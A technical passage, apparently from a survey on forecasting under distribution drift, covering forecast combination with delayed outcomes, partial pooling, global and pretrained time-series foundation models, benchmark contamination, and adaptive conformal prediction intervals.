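Follow the leader fails because outcomes arrive too late to show that a filter has started to go wrong. Suppose a fast filter usually has a squared error of 0.5 and a slow one has 1, but once every 1,000 steps the fast filter breaks down for 24 steps and its squared error rises to 100. If outcomes arrived after one step, a rule that dropped the fast filter after its first bad error would, compared with always using the slow filter, add about 99 to the total squared error in each breakdown and subtract 488 in the calm steps. With a delay of 24 steps, the first bad error becomes visible only when the breakdown is over, so the rule adds about 2,376. Giving more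 weight to recent losses barely helped in the experiments, because the most recent outcomes are still missing.

The median combines the forecasts without needing outcomes. If up to three of the seven forecasts are far off, the median still lies within the range of the other four. On the electricity and traffic data, some individual filters had errors in the thousands, but the bank's error stayed within 8% of the best filter's. Follow the leader did best only on electricity, where the fastest filter was best throughout.

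Fentazi and colleagues argue that delay also undermines rules that learn how to mix forecasts. Their results suggest that this doesn't hold for every such rule, since the ELF-style corrector sets its weights from delayed errors and was the most accurate method on ETTm1 and ETTh2. It mixes only two forecasts, one of them frozen, and averages their errors over roughly 100 steps, so it reacts less abruptly than a rule that picks a single filter.

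The median has the opposite weakness. Six of its seven forecasts come from adapting filters, so it tends to follow them even when the frozen model is more accurate. On ETTh2, the bank's error was 1.57 at a delay of 48 steps and 1.75 at 96, both significantly worse than the frozen model's 1.37. COSA's error was 2.13 at a delay of 96. The ELF-style corrector shifted weight back to the frozen model as its own linear forecaster got worse, and its error was 1.33, not significantly different from the frozen model's. But its computing time grows with the square of the input length, and Fentazi and colleagues did not run it on the two datasets with hundreds of variables.

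### The case for adaptation

The audit has several limits. Fentazi and colleagues tested the published methods on only one type of network and one horizon, and on three of the datasets they used a single trained copy of that network. They also designed the filter bank that they compared with the published methods. They did not tune the published methods for each dataset, although the settings affected the results. On one copy of the ETTh2 model, COSA's error was 1.53 with the default settings and 1.24 with the settings in the released scripts, which matched the frozen model's error. On ETTm1, the script settings were worse than the defaults.

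Updating the whole network gave better results than the audit's small correctors. In Zhao and Shen's experiments, one ordinary gradient step per time step, using only outcomes that had already arrived, reduced the error of PatchTST and iTransformer in all 30 combinations of model, dataset and horizon, by about 0.5% on traffic and up to 27% on ETTh2. They used the same five datasets as the audit but trained on a slightly smaller share of each record, and they did not report significance tests. A gain of half a percent could therefore be noise, but reductions in all 30 combinations are unlikely to be.

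Li, Liu and colleagues (2027) build on Proceed in *Unmix Drift*, released in November 2026 ahead of a conference. They argue that Proceed loses information by reducing each example to one summary before comparing the summaries. Their method splits each summary into two learned components, compares each component with its counterpart, and combines the differences. The components are shares that add up to one, so when one rises the other falls by the same amount, and a plain average of the two changes would be zero. The method therefore gives more weight to the component whose raw value changed more in relative terms. Replacing these weights with a plain average raised the error by 2.5% for iTransformer and 8.1% for PatchTST.

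When models could use outcomes only after they arrived, Unmix Drift had a lower squared error than Proceed in 44 of 45 settings, by 2.7% on average. Both methods take 1.6 to 2.6 times as long per step as ordinary gradient updates. The comparison depends on how well Li and colleagues reproduced Proceed. Their figures match Zhao and Shen's for the other methods that both papers tested, but not for Proceed. Unmix Drift's error is lower than the one Zhao and Shen published for Proceed in only 28 of the 45 settings. For example, when the convolutional network forecasts weather data 48 steps ahead, Unmix Drift's error is 1.205, while Proceed's is 1.233 in Li and colleagues' reproduction and 0.959 in Zhao and Shen's paper.

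Updating can make forecasts worse even when a method uses no outcomes before they arrive. In 13 of the 15 settings Li and colleagues tested, PatchTST did worse when updated with the method of Lau and colleagues, which trains partly on substitute outcomes, than when left frozen. Li and colleagues and Zhao and Shen both report gains over a frozen network, but neither paper compares its methods with the simplest alternatives, persistence and seasonal-naive forecasts.

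## Learning from other series: global and pretrained models

Updates and correctors learn from the outcomes of the series they forecast, and a short series provides these slowly. Data from other series may be available immediately. If the shop belongs to a chain, for example, the manager already has years of sales figures from the other branches.

### Partial pooling

Suppose the chain opens a new branch, which sells an average of 126 units in its first four months. The established branches average 110. Their true levels vary around that mean with a variance of 25, and the monthly noise again has a variance of 100. The manager could forecast 126, which ignores the other branches, or 110, which ignores the new branch's own sales. *Partial pooling* takes a weighted average of the two:

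$$\hat\mu = w\,\bar y + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

Here $\bar y$ is the branch's own average over $n$ months, $m$ is the group mean, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\tau^2$ is the variance between branches. The two estimates have independent errors, so the expected squared error of the weighted average is $w^2\sigma^2/n + (1-w)^2\tau^2$, and this $w$ minimises it. For the new branch, $\sigma^2/n$ and $\tau^2$ are both 25, so the weight is one half and the estimate is 118. Its expected squared error is 12.5, half that of either estimate alone. This is the earlier rule for shrinking seasonal effects, with the group mean in place of zero.

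| Months of own data | Weight on own average | Error, own average | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The group mean alone has an error of 25 throughout. Pooling helps most in the first months and hardly matters after three years.

In practice the manager must also estimate the group mean and the variance between branches. If every branch had only four months of data, the expected squared error with estimated weights would be about 16 in a chain of ten branches and 13 in a chain of 100. Pooling can also worsen the estimate for an unusual branch. An airport branch with a true level of 150 would get an estimate of about 130 after four months, with a squared error of about 406 instead of 25 without pooling.

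Pooling helps more after a change that affects many series. Suppose a recession lowers sales by 20 units at 50 branches in the same month. The month-to-month change at one branch has a standard deviation of 14, so its manager can't be sure that sales have really dropped. The average change across all 50 has a standard deviation of 2 if the noise is independent across branches, so the chain can measure the drop within a month. But if a competitor closes next to one branch, the other 49 are unaffected, and pooling pulls that branch's estimate back towards the old level.

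### One model for many series

Partial pooling shares information about a level. A global model shares the whole forecasting rule, because one set of parameters serves every series. Forecasters long assumed that this works only when the series are similar. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, prove that similarity is not necessary:

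1. A local method takes a series and returns a forecast. If two series are identical, it returns the same forecast for both.
2. In a finite set of series, each distinct series therefore has exactly one local forecast.
3. A single function can assign each series its own local forecast, however different the series are.

The argument fails for regression problems in general, where two cases can have identical inputs but different outcomes. It also requires the function to take the whole series as input. Suppose two branches both sold 100, 110 and 120 units in the last three months. One has fluctuated around 110 for years, and the other has grown by 10 units every month. Sensible local forecasts are 110 and 130, but a global model that uses only those three months must give both branches the same forecast. With twelve months of input, it can give them different forecasts. Global models therefore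 need longer input windows than local ones.

The proof shows that a suitable function exists, not that a forecaster can find it from limited data. For that, Montero-Manso and Hyndman compare two bounds on the gap between past and future error. With $K$ independent series, $N$ effective observations in each, and a failure probability of $\delta$, the gaps are at most

$$\text{local: } \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i}\log\lvert H_i\rvert + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}, \qquad \text{global: } \sqrt{\frac{\log\lvert J\rvert + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}.$$

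$H_i$ is the set of rules from which the local method chooses for series $i$, and $J$ is the set from which the global method chooses one rule for all series. The local sum grows with every added series but the global term does not, so a global model can be as complex as all the local models together and have the same guarantee. By this count, 1,000 branches with three lags each would allow a global autoregression with 3,000 lags, far more than the shop's 40 months of data could supply.

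The comparison is a heuristic, since a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error. It applies to the average over all the series, and for any single series the local bound is better. It also assumes that the series are independent. If the noise at 100 branches has a correlation of 0.2 between any two of them, their average is only as informative as the average of 4.8 independent branches. The bound also assumes that past and new data come from the same processes, so it does not cover drift.

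Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted global linear autoregressions by least squares, without giving them any seasonal information. On datasets that included the 100,000 series of the M4 competition, these models were competitive with automatic methods fitted to each series and used about a thousandth as many parameters. A forecaster can also divide the series into groups and fit one model to each group, as a compromise between one global model and one model per series. Even random groups can help when a single model fits a large set poorly.

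### Forecasting without fitting

A time-series foundation model extends the pool to series that have nothing to do with the one being forecast. Chen and Wang describe it as a change in the order of operations: estimation happens before the forecaster has seen the target series. A *zero-shot* forecast then works as follows:

1. The developers train a network on a very large collection of series, adjusting its parameters until it predicts the continuation of each stretch well.
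2. The forecaster gives the trained network the recent history of a new series, called the *context*. The network rescales the history and divides it into units. The original Chronos, from Amazon, sorts each value into one of many bins, and Google's TimesFM-3 groups 32 consecutive values into a patch.
3. The network weights the units according to what they contain and returns a forecast, often as several quantiles for each future step.
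4. When a new value arrives, the forecaster adds it to the context. The parameters stay as they were.

The context length therefore acts as a window. Older values cannot influence the forecast, and the network determines how much weight each value within the context gets. An estimation window must contain enough observations to fit a model, but a context can be very short because the network does not estimate parameters from it. The shop's manager must still choose whether to give the network all 40 months or only the last 12. The longer context includes the obsolete level, but it also contains evidence that this series can jump.

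Some models also accept other series in the context, which lets them pool information across series at forecast time. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports gains from this even on benchmarks that score each series separately. *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners* (Sen and Zhou, 2025) describes continued pretraining that teaches a model to use these added series.

Google released the current leader, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. It has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points, some of them synthetic (Jain and Sen, 2026, *TimesFM-3*). It ranked first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. In October, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorted benchmark series into eight structural types and found that TimesFM-3 ranked first on at least five of them in every collection. Its main rivals are Amazon's Chronos-2,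 from October 2025, and Toto 2.0, from the monitoring company Datadog. In September, *t0* (2026) introduced an open model with 256 million parameters, which placed third on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench among the zero-shot models in the paper's comparison.

These models now beat most methods fitted to the target data. Chen and Wang used GIFT-Eval's public results of July 2026 to divide each method's error on 97 tasks by that of the seasonal-naive forecast. Automatic ARIMA scored 0.912, the best neural network in their table that was fitted to the target data scored 0.816, and Chronos-2 scored 0.485. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, found that further training on the target data consistently improved on zero-shot use. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) is less favourable, citing recent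 benchmarks as evidence that foundation models do not outperform finely tuned models built for one task.

The case for zero-shot forecasting is strongest when the series is short, and Auer, Podest and colleagues (2025), who built a smaller model called TiRex, make the same point about scarce training data. The shop has 12 months of data from its present market, but the seasonal model discussed earlier needs at least 17. A pretrained network has no such minimum, because it learned from other series what yearly patterns look like. But with so little context, the forecast depends mostly on those other series, just as the estimate for the new branch depended mostly on the group mean.

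### A library of changes

It is less clear whether the same approach copes with drift. *CLOUDADV* (2026), a paper on choosing server sizes in cloud computing, argues that a zero-shot model has no fitted parameters that could become stale, so it needs no trigger for retraining. This is true of parameters fitted to the target series, but the pretrained parameters still reflect how the series in the pretraining corpus behaved.

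A better argument is that the corpus works as a library of changes. It contains many series that jumped, bent, or returned to an old level, and the network has learned what usually came next. Suppose the shop's level can only be 100 or 120 and never falls back after a jump. Sales have been at 100, and then come in at exactly 120 every month. With normal noise and a standard deviation of 10, Bayes' rule gives the best estimate of the current level, which depends on how often series in the library jump:

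| Jumps in the library | After 1 month at 120 | After 2 months | After 3 months | After 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 40 months | 103 | 112 | 119 | 120 |
| One per 400 months | 100 | 103 | 111 | 118 |
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The estimate in the first two rows follows the jump within months, even though the parameters never change. The shop's own record contains only one jump, which is too few to learn how quickly to react. Every forecasting method has to assume some limit on change. Here the limit comes from the library, and the forecaster only has to assume that this series will change the way the library's series did.

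The last row shows the objection, since a forecaster who has never seen a level jump treats every month at 120 as noise, no matter how many follow. Chen and Wang note that some theories interpret learning from context as implicit Bayesian inference, with the pretrained network supplying the prior. But the proofs make assumptions about how the examples depend on each other, and these may not hold for a forecasting context, which is a single, often non-stationary path.

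A trillion time points will include plenty of level jumps, but they are less likely to prepare a model for a change in how a series responds to something outside it. Jain and Sen describe forecasting ice cream sales with TimesFM-3 when the seller supplies its planned promotions. The model learns from past promotions in the context how much they raise sales, then applies this to future ones. The kiosk's context contains no earlier closure of a café, so the model cannot learn the effect of one from it until sales have already changed.

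### Electricity prices in calm and extreme hours

Average scores can hide such failures. Bishi and colleagues cite a study of traffic speeds in which an average error of 3 miles per hour hid errors near 11 when the regime changed. Electricity prices are a harder test, since they spike and depend on demand, weather and fuel costs as well as their own past.

Pan and Ezzat (2026), in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested four foundation models on forecasting the next day's 24 hourly prices. Their first dataset, GEFCom2014, comes from a forecasting competition, so they could rank the models against the original entries. The best, Toto 1.0, came eighth. Because the data is old and public, it may have been in the models' training corpora, which would more likely have helped than hurt their results.

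They built the second dataset, GridStatus2025, to reduce that risk. It tests forecasts on prices from 2025, after the disclosed training data of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 end. Models that needed fitting could use the three years before. Pan and Ezzat ran each foundation model on past prices alone and again with external inputs such as demand, solar output and fuel prices. These are the mean absolute errors:

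| Model | Prices only | With external inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 4.698 | 4.105 |
| TabPFN-TS | 5.320 | 4.521 |
| Toto 1.0 | 4.960 | 4.935 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 4.972 | 4.982 |

CING-LEAR, a method designed for electricity prices, had an error of 4.202, compared with 5.791 for the seasonal-naive forecast. The foundation models beat all six general-purpose neural networks trained on the market's own data, the best of which had an error of 5.683. A neural network designed for electricity prices had an error of 4.942, close to those of Toto and TimesFM-2.5. Automatic ARIMA, at 4.638, had a lower error than any foundation model given only prices. External inputs reduced Chronos-2's error by 13% but did almost nothing for TimesFM-2.5 and Toto. A plain average of the forecasts from CING-LEAR and Chronos-2 with external inputs had the lowest error, 3.922.

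Pan and Ezzat also scored price spikes separately, defined as hours with prices in the lowest or highest 5% of the test year. Chronos-2 with external inputs and CING-LEAR held up well in these hours, and the average of their forecasts was the most accurate in both spikes and calm hours. The general-purpose neural networks lost relatively less accuracy in spikes, but only because they were already inaccurate in calm hours. Selecting hours by their outcome makes every forecast look worse, since even an ideal forecast of the mean will miss many extreme values. The result therefore compares methods on extreme prices but does not show how quickly any of them detects a lasting change in the market.

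Toto was the best foundation model on the 2014 data but did worse than Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS on the 2025 data. Pan and Ezzat acknowledge that the markets differ, but they see this change as a reason to take contamination seriously.

### Contamination

*Contamination* means that a model was pretrained on the test data or on closely related data. The leakage is *direct* if the pretraining corpus included the test series itself, and *indirect* if it included a related series, such as one from another sensor that recorded the same weather on the same days. Copies are hard to find because the same series can reappear under a new name or scale. For example, *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a public dataset that is a subset of Australian electricity demand divided by 1,000. To detect contamination, it proposes training a model briefly on a suspect dataset and checking whether the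 loss falls unusually fast while the parameters hardly change.

Indirect leakage matters especially for tests of drift. If the pretraining corpus contains other chains' sales during a recession, a test on the shop's sales in the same recession does not show how the model performs when conditions change unexpectedly. Testing on data recorded after the model's release removes this problem, but some advantages of pretraining on related data remain.

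Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared six pretrained models with seven other methods on data from 2026. They say that all six models predate the test period, but TimesFM-3 came out eight months into it. According to its model card, reproduced in Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, its Wikipedia training data dates to November 2023 and its Google Trends data to the end of 2022, so it probably had not seen the test values. The pretrained models won on five of seven groups of series. They lost to Theta, a simple statistical method, on Danish electricity data. On exchange rates, no method differed detectably from the seasonal-naive forecast.

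The largest gains came on Wikipedia page views, where the best pretrained model's error was 17% to 28% lower than the best classical method's, compared with about 12.5% lower on weather and air quality. Wikipedia page views also make up most of the TimesFM corpus. To check whether this explains the pattern, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on each series, so that a series' difficulty affected all of them. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia data and 0.09 places better elsewhere, so they appear to have learned how page views behave from their training data, even though the test values were new.

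The effect is modest and comes from one corpus and one matching domain. On monthly page views, Chronos-2 was slightly more accurate than TimesFM-3. Every forecast starts on 1 January 2026, which makes the design weak for studying drift. The electricity and weather forecasts cover only the next 48 hours, so the electricity result comes from 46 series over New Year's Day and the day after. Because those series share the same holiday, they amount to far fewer than 46 independent cases.

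### How much contamination helps

Comparing a model's accuracy on old and new data does not measure contamination, because the data may have changed too. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) encountered this problem with daily rainfall at US gauges in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*. Chronos forecast windows from 2024 onwards more accurately than windows from 2010 to 2014, although it could not have been trained on the later ones. Simple statistics also differed enough between the two periods to distinguish them without a forecasting model.

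Yang and colleagues therefore compared rain gauges within the same years. One network of gauges is in the Chronos corpus, and they matched 299 of its windows to the released training files value by value. Neighbouring gauges are not in the corpus. The four Chronos models did slightly worse on the gauges they had trained on than on the neighbouring ones. Models from three other families, whose published corpora do not list the gauges, also did worse on them. After adjusting for how hard each window was to forecast, Yang and colleagues put an upper limit of 5.2% on the advantage from having trained on a gauge, measured in the model's training loss, or 5.7% when they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms. A 5% advantage would mean giving about 10% more probability to the rainfall that occurred.

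The study would have reliably detected only a true advantage of 11.5% or more, so the limit is low partly because of the direction in which the estimate fell. The limit also covers only what a model gains from seeing a particular gauge on particular days. Familiarity with American rainfall helps a model equally on both groups of gauges, so the difference between the groups cannot measure that benefit.

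A second experiment suggests why the advantage is small. Yang and colleagues planted copies of rainfall windows in a small training set and continued training six models from four families. Most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to an exact copy before they forecast it measurably better than unseen windows, and Moirai showed no effect after 320. In Chronos's original pretraining, each day of a gauge's record appeared in roughly one training example, and a whole window almost never appeared. TimesFM was more sensitive and was the only family that clearly benefited from near-duplicates and from blends of a test window with other series. Its pretraining passed over the corpus several times.

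Earlier estimates were larger than the rainfall study's. Yang and colleagues report that when Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer with and without correlated series from the same period, the average error changed by about 12%. Aksu and colleagues retrained Moirai without the training portions of their benchmark's datasets. The original model had scored better on most of the affected datasets, with a larger advantage at longer horizons. These experiments changed whole collections of training data, while the rainfall study isolated individual records. This may explain much of the gap between the estimates, since a model learns about a domain from a collection, as well as about particular values.

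A model can forecast well without pretraining on real series. Pan and Ezzat describe TabPFN-TS as relying on synthetic pretraining data, yet when given external inputs it beat Toto and TimesFM-2.5 on the 2025 electricity prices.

### The TIME benchmark

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) responded to contamination by building TIME, a benchmark of 50 datasets and 98 forecasting tasks. They collected data that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, from government portals, companies, open repositories and competitions. Automatic checks flagged missing values, near-constant series and pure noise, and people decided what to keep. They also chose each forecast horizon to suit the application, instead of using the same one for every dataset.

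Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex did best among the 12 foundation models tested, and newer versions consistently beat their predecessors. Qiao and colleagues conclude that recent progress is real and does not come from fitting old benchmarks. Their data are new to benchmarks, but undisclosed training corpora may still contain them or related series. TIME is also public now, so later models can train on it. For this reason, Moghadasi and Ghaderi avoid a fixed file and release programs that download the latest data. They also want benchmarks to hold out whole domains, which would require developers to disclose what their corpora contain.

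On TIME, most models improved on the seasonal-naive forecast by more when the series was non-stationary. Some of the larger improvement arises because the seasonal-naive forecast does poorly after a change in level. Chronos-2 was best on stationary series and TimesFM-2.5 on non-stationary ones, while Toto ranked sixth on stationary series and third on non-stationary ones. The classification is rough, because Qiao and colleagues used a unit-root test, which can mistake a single break for a random walk, and classified each series as a whole. A series that changed years before the test period therefore counts as non-stationary even if nothing changed while the models were forecasting it.

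On highly variable series, the models tended to produce nearly flat forecasts, which can score well. In one example, TimesFM-2.5 predicted none of the distinct spikes in a series, yet its error was about two thirds of the baseline's.

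## Prediction intervals when the distribution drifts

A nearly flat forecast of a spiky series can score well without preparing its user for the next spike. A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. The share of outcomes that fall inside is the interval's *coverage*. Textbook intervals usually assume normally distributed errors. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, instead ranks a method's past errors to set the interval's width. When the distribution drifts, those errors may not predict the size of the next one.

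### Ranking past errors

The simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, works with any forecasting model:

1. Fit the model to the earlier part of the record.
2. Forecast the rest of the record and write down the $n$ absolute errors.
3. Choose a miss rate $\alpha$, such as 0.1 for a 90% interval. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
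4. Use this error as the half-width of the interval around the next forecast.

Suppose the shop's manager always forecast 100 units before the jump, and the absolute errors in 19 of those months were 1, 2, 3, …, 19 units. The rank for a 90% interval is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the half-width is the 18th smallest error, 18 units, and the interval runs from 82 to 118.

The method assumes that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the next error, ranked together with the 19 past errors, is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20. This is true for any error distribution and any model, though a poor model gives wide intervals.

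The next error is no larger than the largest of $n$ past errors with probability $n/(n+1)$. A finite 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 past errors, and a 90% interval needs 9. With fewer, the rank in step 3 exceeds $n$, and the only interval that keeps the guarantee is infinite. The shop's 12 months in the new market give at most 12 errors, which is enough for a 90% interval, with the largest error as its half-width, but not for a 95% interval.

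The guarantee is also an average over possible records, so an interval built from a single short record can have lower coverage than the guaranteed level. With 19 errors, the true coverage of a 95% interval is below 90% whenever all 19 fall among the smallest 90% of possible errors. This happens with probability $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%.

Some forecasting packages use too few past errors to reach the coverage they state. *pyconformal* (Manokhin, 2026) audited 13 packages and found that statsforecast and mlforecast compute 90% intervals from only two past errors by default. Two errors can't support more than 67% coverage, and in simulations these intervals covered 63% to 65% of outcomes. Neither package gave a warning.

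### When the errors change

The interval from 82 to 118 is based on errors from before the jump to 120. If the manager still forecasts 100 after the jump, the interval covers only 42% of months, assuming normal noise with a standard deviation of 10.

Correlated data are not exchangeable either, because reordering them would destroy the correlation, but weak dependence does little harm. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) simulated three stationary processes, and split conformal intervals covered close to 90% on all of them, using an autoregressive forecaster that had already captured much of the dependence. Strongly correlated errors do more harm. In an example from *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2022), consecutive errors had a correlation of 0.99, and 90% intervals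 based on recent errors covered only 72.6%. The intervals started from 500 past errors, but the AR(1) formula gives such a series an effective sample size of about 2.5 for estimating an average.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate with a level $\alpha_t$ that responds to each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

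Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it covered it, and $\gamma$ is a step size. A miss lowers the level, which tends to widen the next interval. With a target of $\alpha = 0.1$, nine covered outcomes offset one miss.

Suppose the manager uses a step size of 0.05, still forecasts 100 and still ranks the same 19 errors. For simplicity, suppose also that sales are 120 in every month after the jump, so every new error is 20.

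| Month after the jump | Level $\alpha_t$ | Half-width | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 18 | Missed |
| 2 | 0.055 | 19 | Missed |
| 3 to 10 | 0.010 to 0.045 | Infinite | Covered |
| 11 | 0.050 | 19 | Missed |
| 12 to 20 | 0.005 to 0.045 | Infinite | Covered |
| 21 | 0.050 | 19 | Missed |

From then on, each miss is followed by nine infinite intervals. Coverage settles at exactly 90%, but no finite interval ever contains the outcome.

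The manager could do better by adding each new error to the list. After the first miss, the list would contain a 20, and the second interval would have a half-width of 20 and cover sales. Gibbs and Candès recommend re-estimating both the model and the error quantiles as data arrive. Even then, the interval stays centred on the forecast, as *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out for this method and its common extensions. With normal noise, a 90% interval centred on 100 needs a half-width of about 33 to cover sales that average 120. Correcting the forecast to 120 halves the width, to about 16 on each side. Similarly, in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026), no choice of error measure fully restored coverage on a pedestrian-count series that changed during the COVID-19 pandemic when the forecasts could not follow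 the change.

### What the long-run guarantee permits

Gibbs and Candès prove that for any sequence of data, however it drifts,

$$\Big\lvert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha \Big\rvert \;\le\; \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

The proof is short:

1. If the level falls below 0, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so the level rises. If it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the level falls. Each update moves it by less than $\gamma$, so it stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$.
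2. Adding up all the updates gives $\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma\sum_t(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$.
3. By step 1, the left-hand side is at most $\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma$ in absolute value. Dividing by $T\gamma$ gives the bound.

With a step size of 0.05 and a 10% target, the miss rate over $T$ months is guaranteed to be within $19/T$ of the target. Over 40 months, this allows a miss rate of up to 57.5%. Guaranteeing a rate within one percentage point of the target takes 1,900 months.

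Adaptive inference guarantees average coverage over the long run, but *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee coverage at any single step. A forecaster could meet a 90% long-run target without looking at the data by issuing an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time.

Step 2 of the proof also applies to any stretch of the record, so the number of misses beyond the expected share equals the fall in the level divided by $\gamma$. Sanchela and Anand (2026) use a similar identity in *Local Matters* to study coverage over short operating periods. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a run of outcomes, each with a larger error than any before it, could cause 23 misses in a row before the level fell below zero. Average coverage can be good despite such runs. Sanchela and Anand give the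 example of a neural network without adaptive inference, whose 90% intervals for wind power covered 90.2% of 1,000 time steps but only 54.7% in selected 24-hour windows. Their variant of adaptive inference reacts more strongly to recent misses, and they report better coverage within short windows on energy data.

Infinite intervals are inconvenient, but removing them breaks the coverage guarantee. Manokhin found that the packages MAPIE and TorchCP remove infinite intervals by keeping the level within fixed limits. On three drifting sequences with a target miss rate of 10%, MAPIE's version missed 13.7%, 19.8% and 33.4% of outcomes, while the original rule missed 10.1%.

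### Choosing the step size

In the shop example, with a step size of 0.05, the interval misses twice in a row before it becomes infinite. With 0.01 it misses six times, and with 0.005 twelve times, which is the whole year since the jump. A larger step size shortens the run of misses but makes the level fluctuate more when nothing has changed. In examples from *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), larger step sizes made the intervals fluctuate much more while coverage stayed near its target.

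Zaffran and colleagues measured both effects. On the strongly correlated errors described earlier, a step size of 0.01 raised coverage from 72.6% to 90%, and 0.05 raised it to 92%, but large step sizes produced more infinite intervals. On exchangeable errors, adaptation brings no benefit, and they prove that it increases the average width roughly in proportion to the step size $\gamma$. In their example with normal errors, a step size of 0.03 increased the average width by 1.59%.

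They also tried using whichever step size had worked best so far, but this covered too few outcomes, much as following the leader failed for forecast correctors. Running many step sizes and averaging the intervals, with weights based on past performance, kept coverage above 89.8% in their main simulations. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a related method that adapts to changes in the size of the shifts. All these methods learn from outcomes, so label delay slows them too.

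A suitable error measure reduces the need for large steps. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of stock prices and divided each error by the forecast, so that errors from calm and turbulent periods were comparable. With a step size of 0.005, coverage stayed close to 90% through the 2008 financial crisis. When they used the same step size without dividing the errors, coverage swung much further from the target.

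### Weighting recent errors

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) keep the target miss rate $\alpha$ fixed and give old errors less weight. The forecaster chooses in advance a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each past error. The unseen next error gets a weight of 1 and counts as infinite. The interval's half-width is the smallest error such that errors up to that size carry at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

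Their bound holds for any data:

$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the errors and their joint distribution after swapping error $i$ with the error of the next forecast. If the data are exchangeable, every $d_i$ is zero and weighting loses no coverage. The loss of coverage is large only if errors from a different regime keep a large share of the weight.

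For the shop's 40 months, suppose that $d_i$ takes its maximum of 1 for the 28 old months and is 0 for the other 12. With equal weights, the bound allows a coverage loss of up to 28/41, or 68 percentage points. If the weights shrink by a factor of 0.91 per month into the past, as in exponential discounting, the bound allows a loss of up to 28 points. The weights can't shrink much faster, because a 90% interval is finite only if the weights of the past errors add up to at least 9. With 40 months, the smallest factor that meets this condition is slightly above 0.9.

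Barber and colleagues tested the method with a factor of 0.99 on simulated data and on electricity transfers between two Australian states. They used a variant of conformal prediction that does not set data aside. The table gives coverage of 90% intervals, with average width in brackets:

| Method | Two abrupt changes | Steady drift | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.5% (5.99) | 83.8% (3.73) | 85.2% (0.565) |
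| Weighted errors | 88.4% (6.83) | 88.8% (4.29) | 89.0% (0.606) |
| Weighted errors and weighted model fit | 90.6% (4.13) | 90.7% (3.45) | 89.3% (0.527) |

Weighting the errors restored most of the coverage by widening the intervals. Weighting the model's training data as well made the forecasts more accurate, so the intervals became narrower than they were without any weighting.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights past cases by how much more likely their inputs are under the new distribution. If only the inputs have shifted, this is a better basis for weights than age. In a hot summer, the kiosk's errors on earlier hot days would count more, however old they are. The method needs a good estimate of how the input distribution changed, and it fails if the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed too.

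### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Stocker and colleagues also simulated a permanent rise of one noise standard deviation at the start of a 300-step test period, with a forecaster that never updated. Coverage fell to about 84% for split conformal intervals and to 81% for intervals based on the last 50 errors before the test. It stayed near 90% for adaptive inference and for EnbPI, a method that replaces its oldest errors with new ones as outcomes arrive. EnbPI had the widest intervals on the stationary processes.

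Some of the reported successes are hard to explain. Exponentially weighted errors also reached about 90% coverage, although all of those errors came from before the shift, like the ones in the failed window. Adaptive inference reportedly worked even with a step size of 0.001. At a miss rate of 16%, that step size lowers the level by only about 0.02 over the whole test, which is too little to close the six-point gap.

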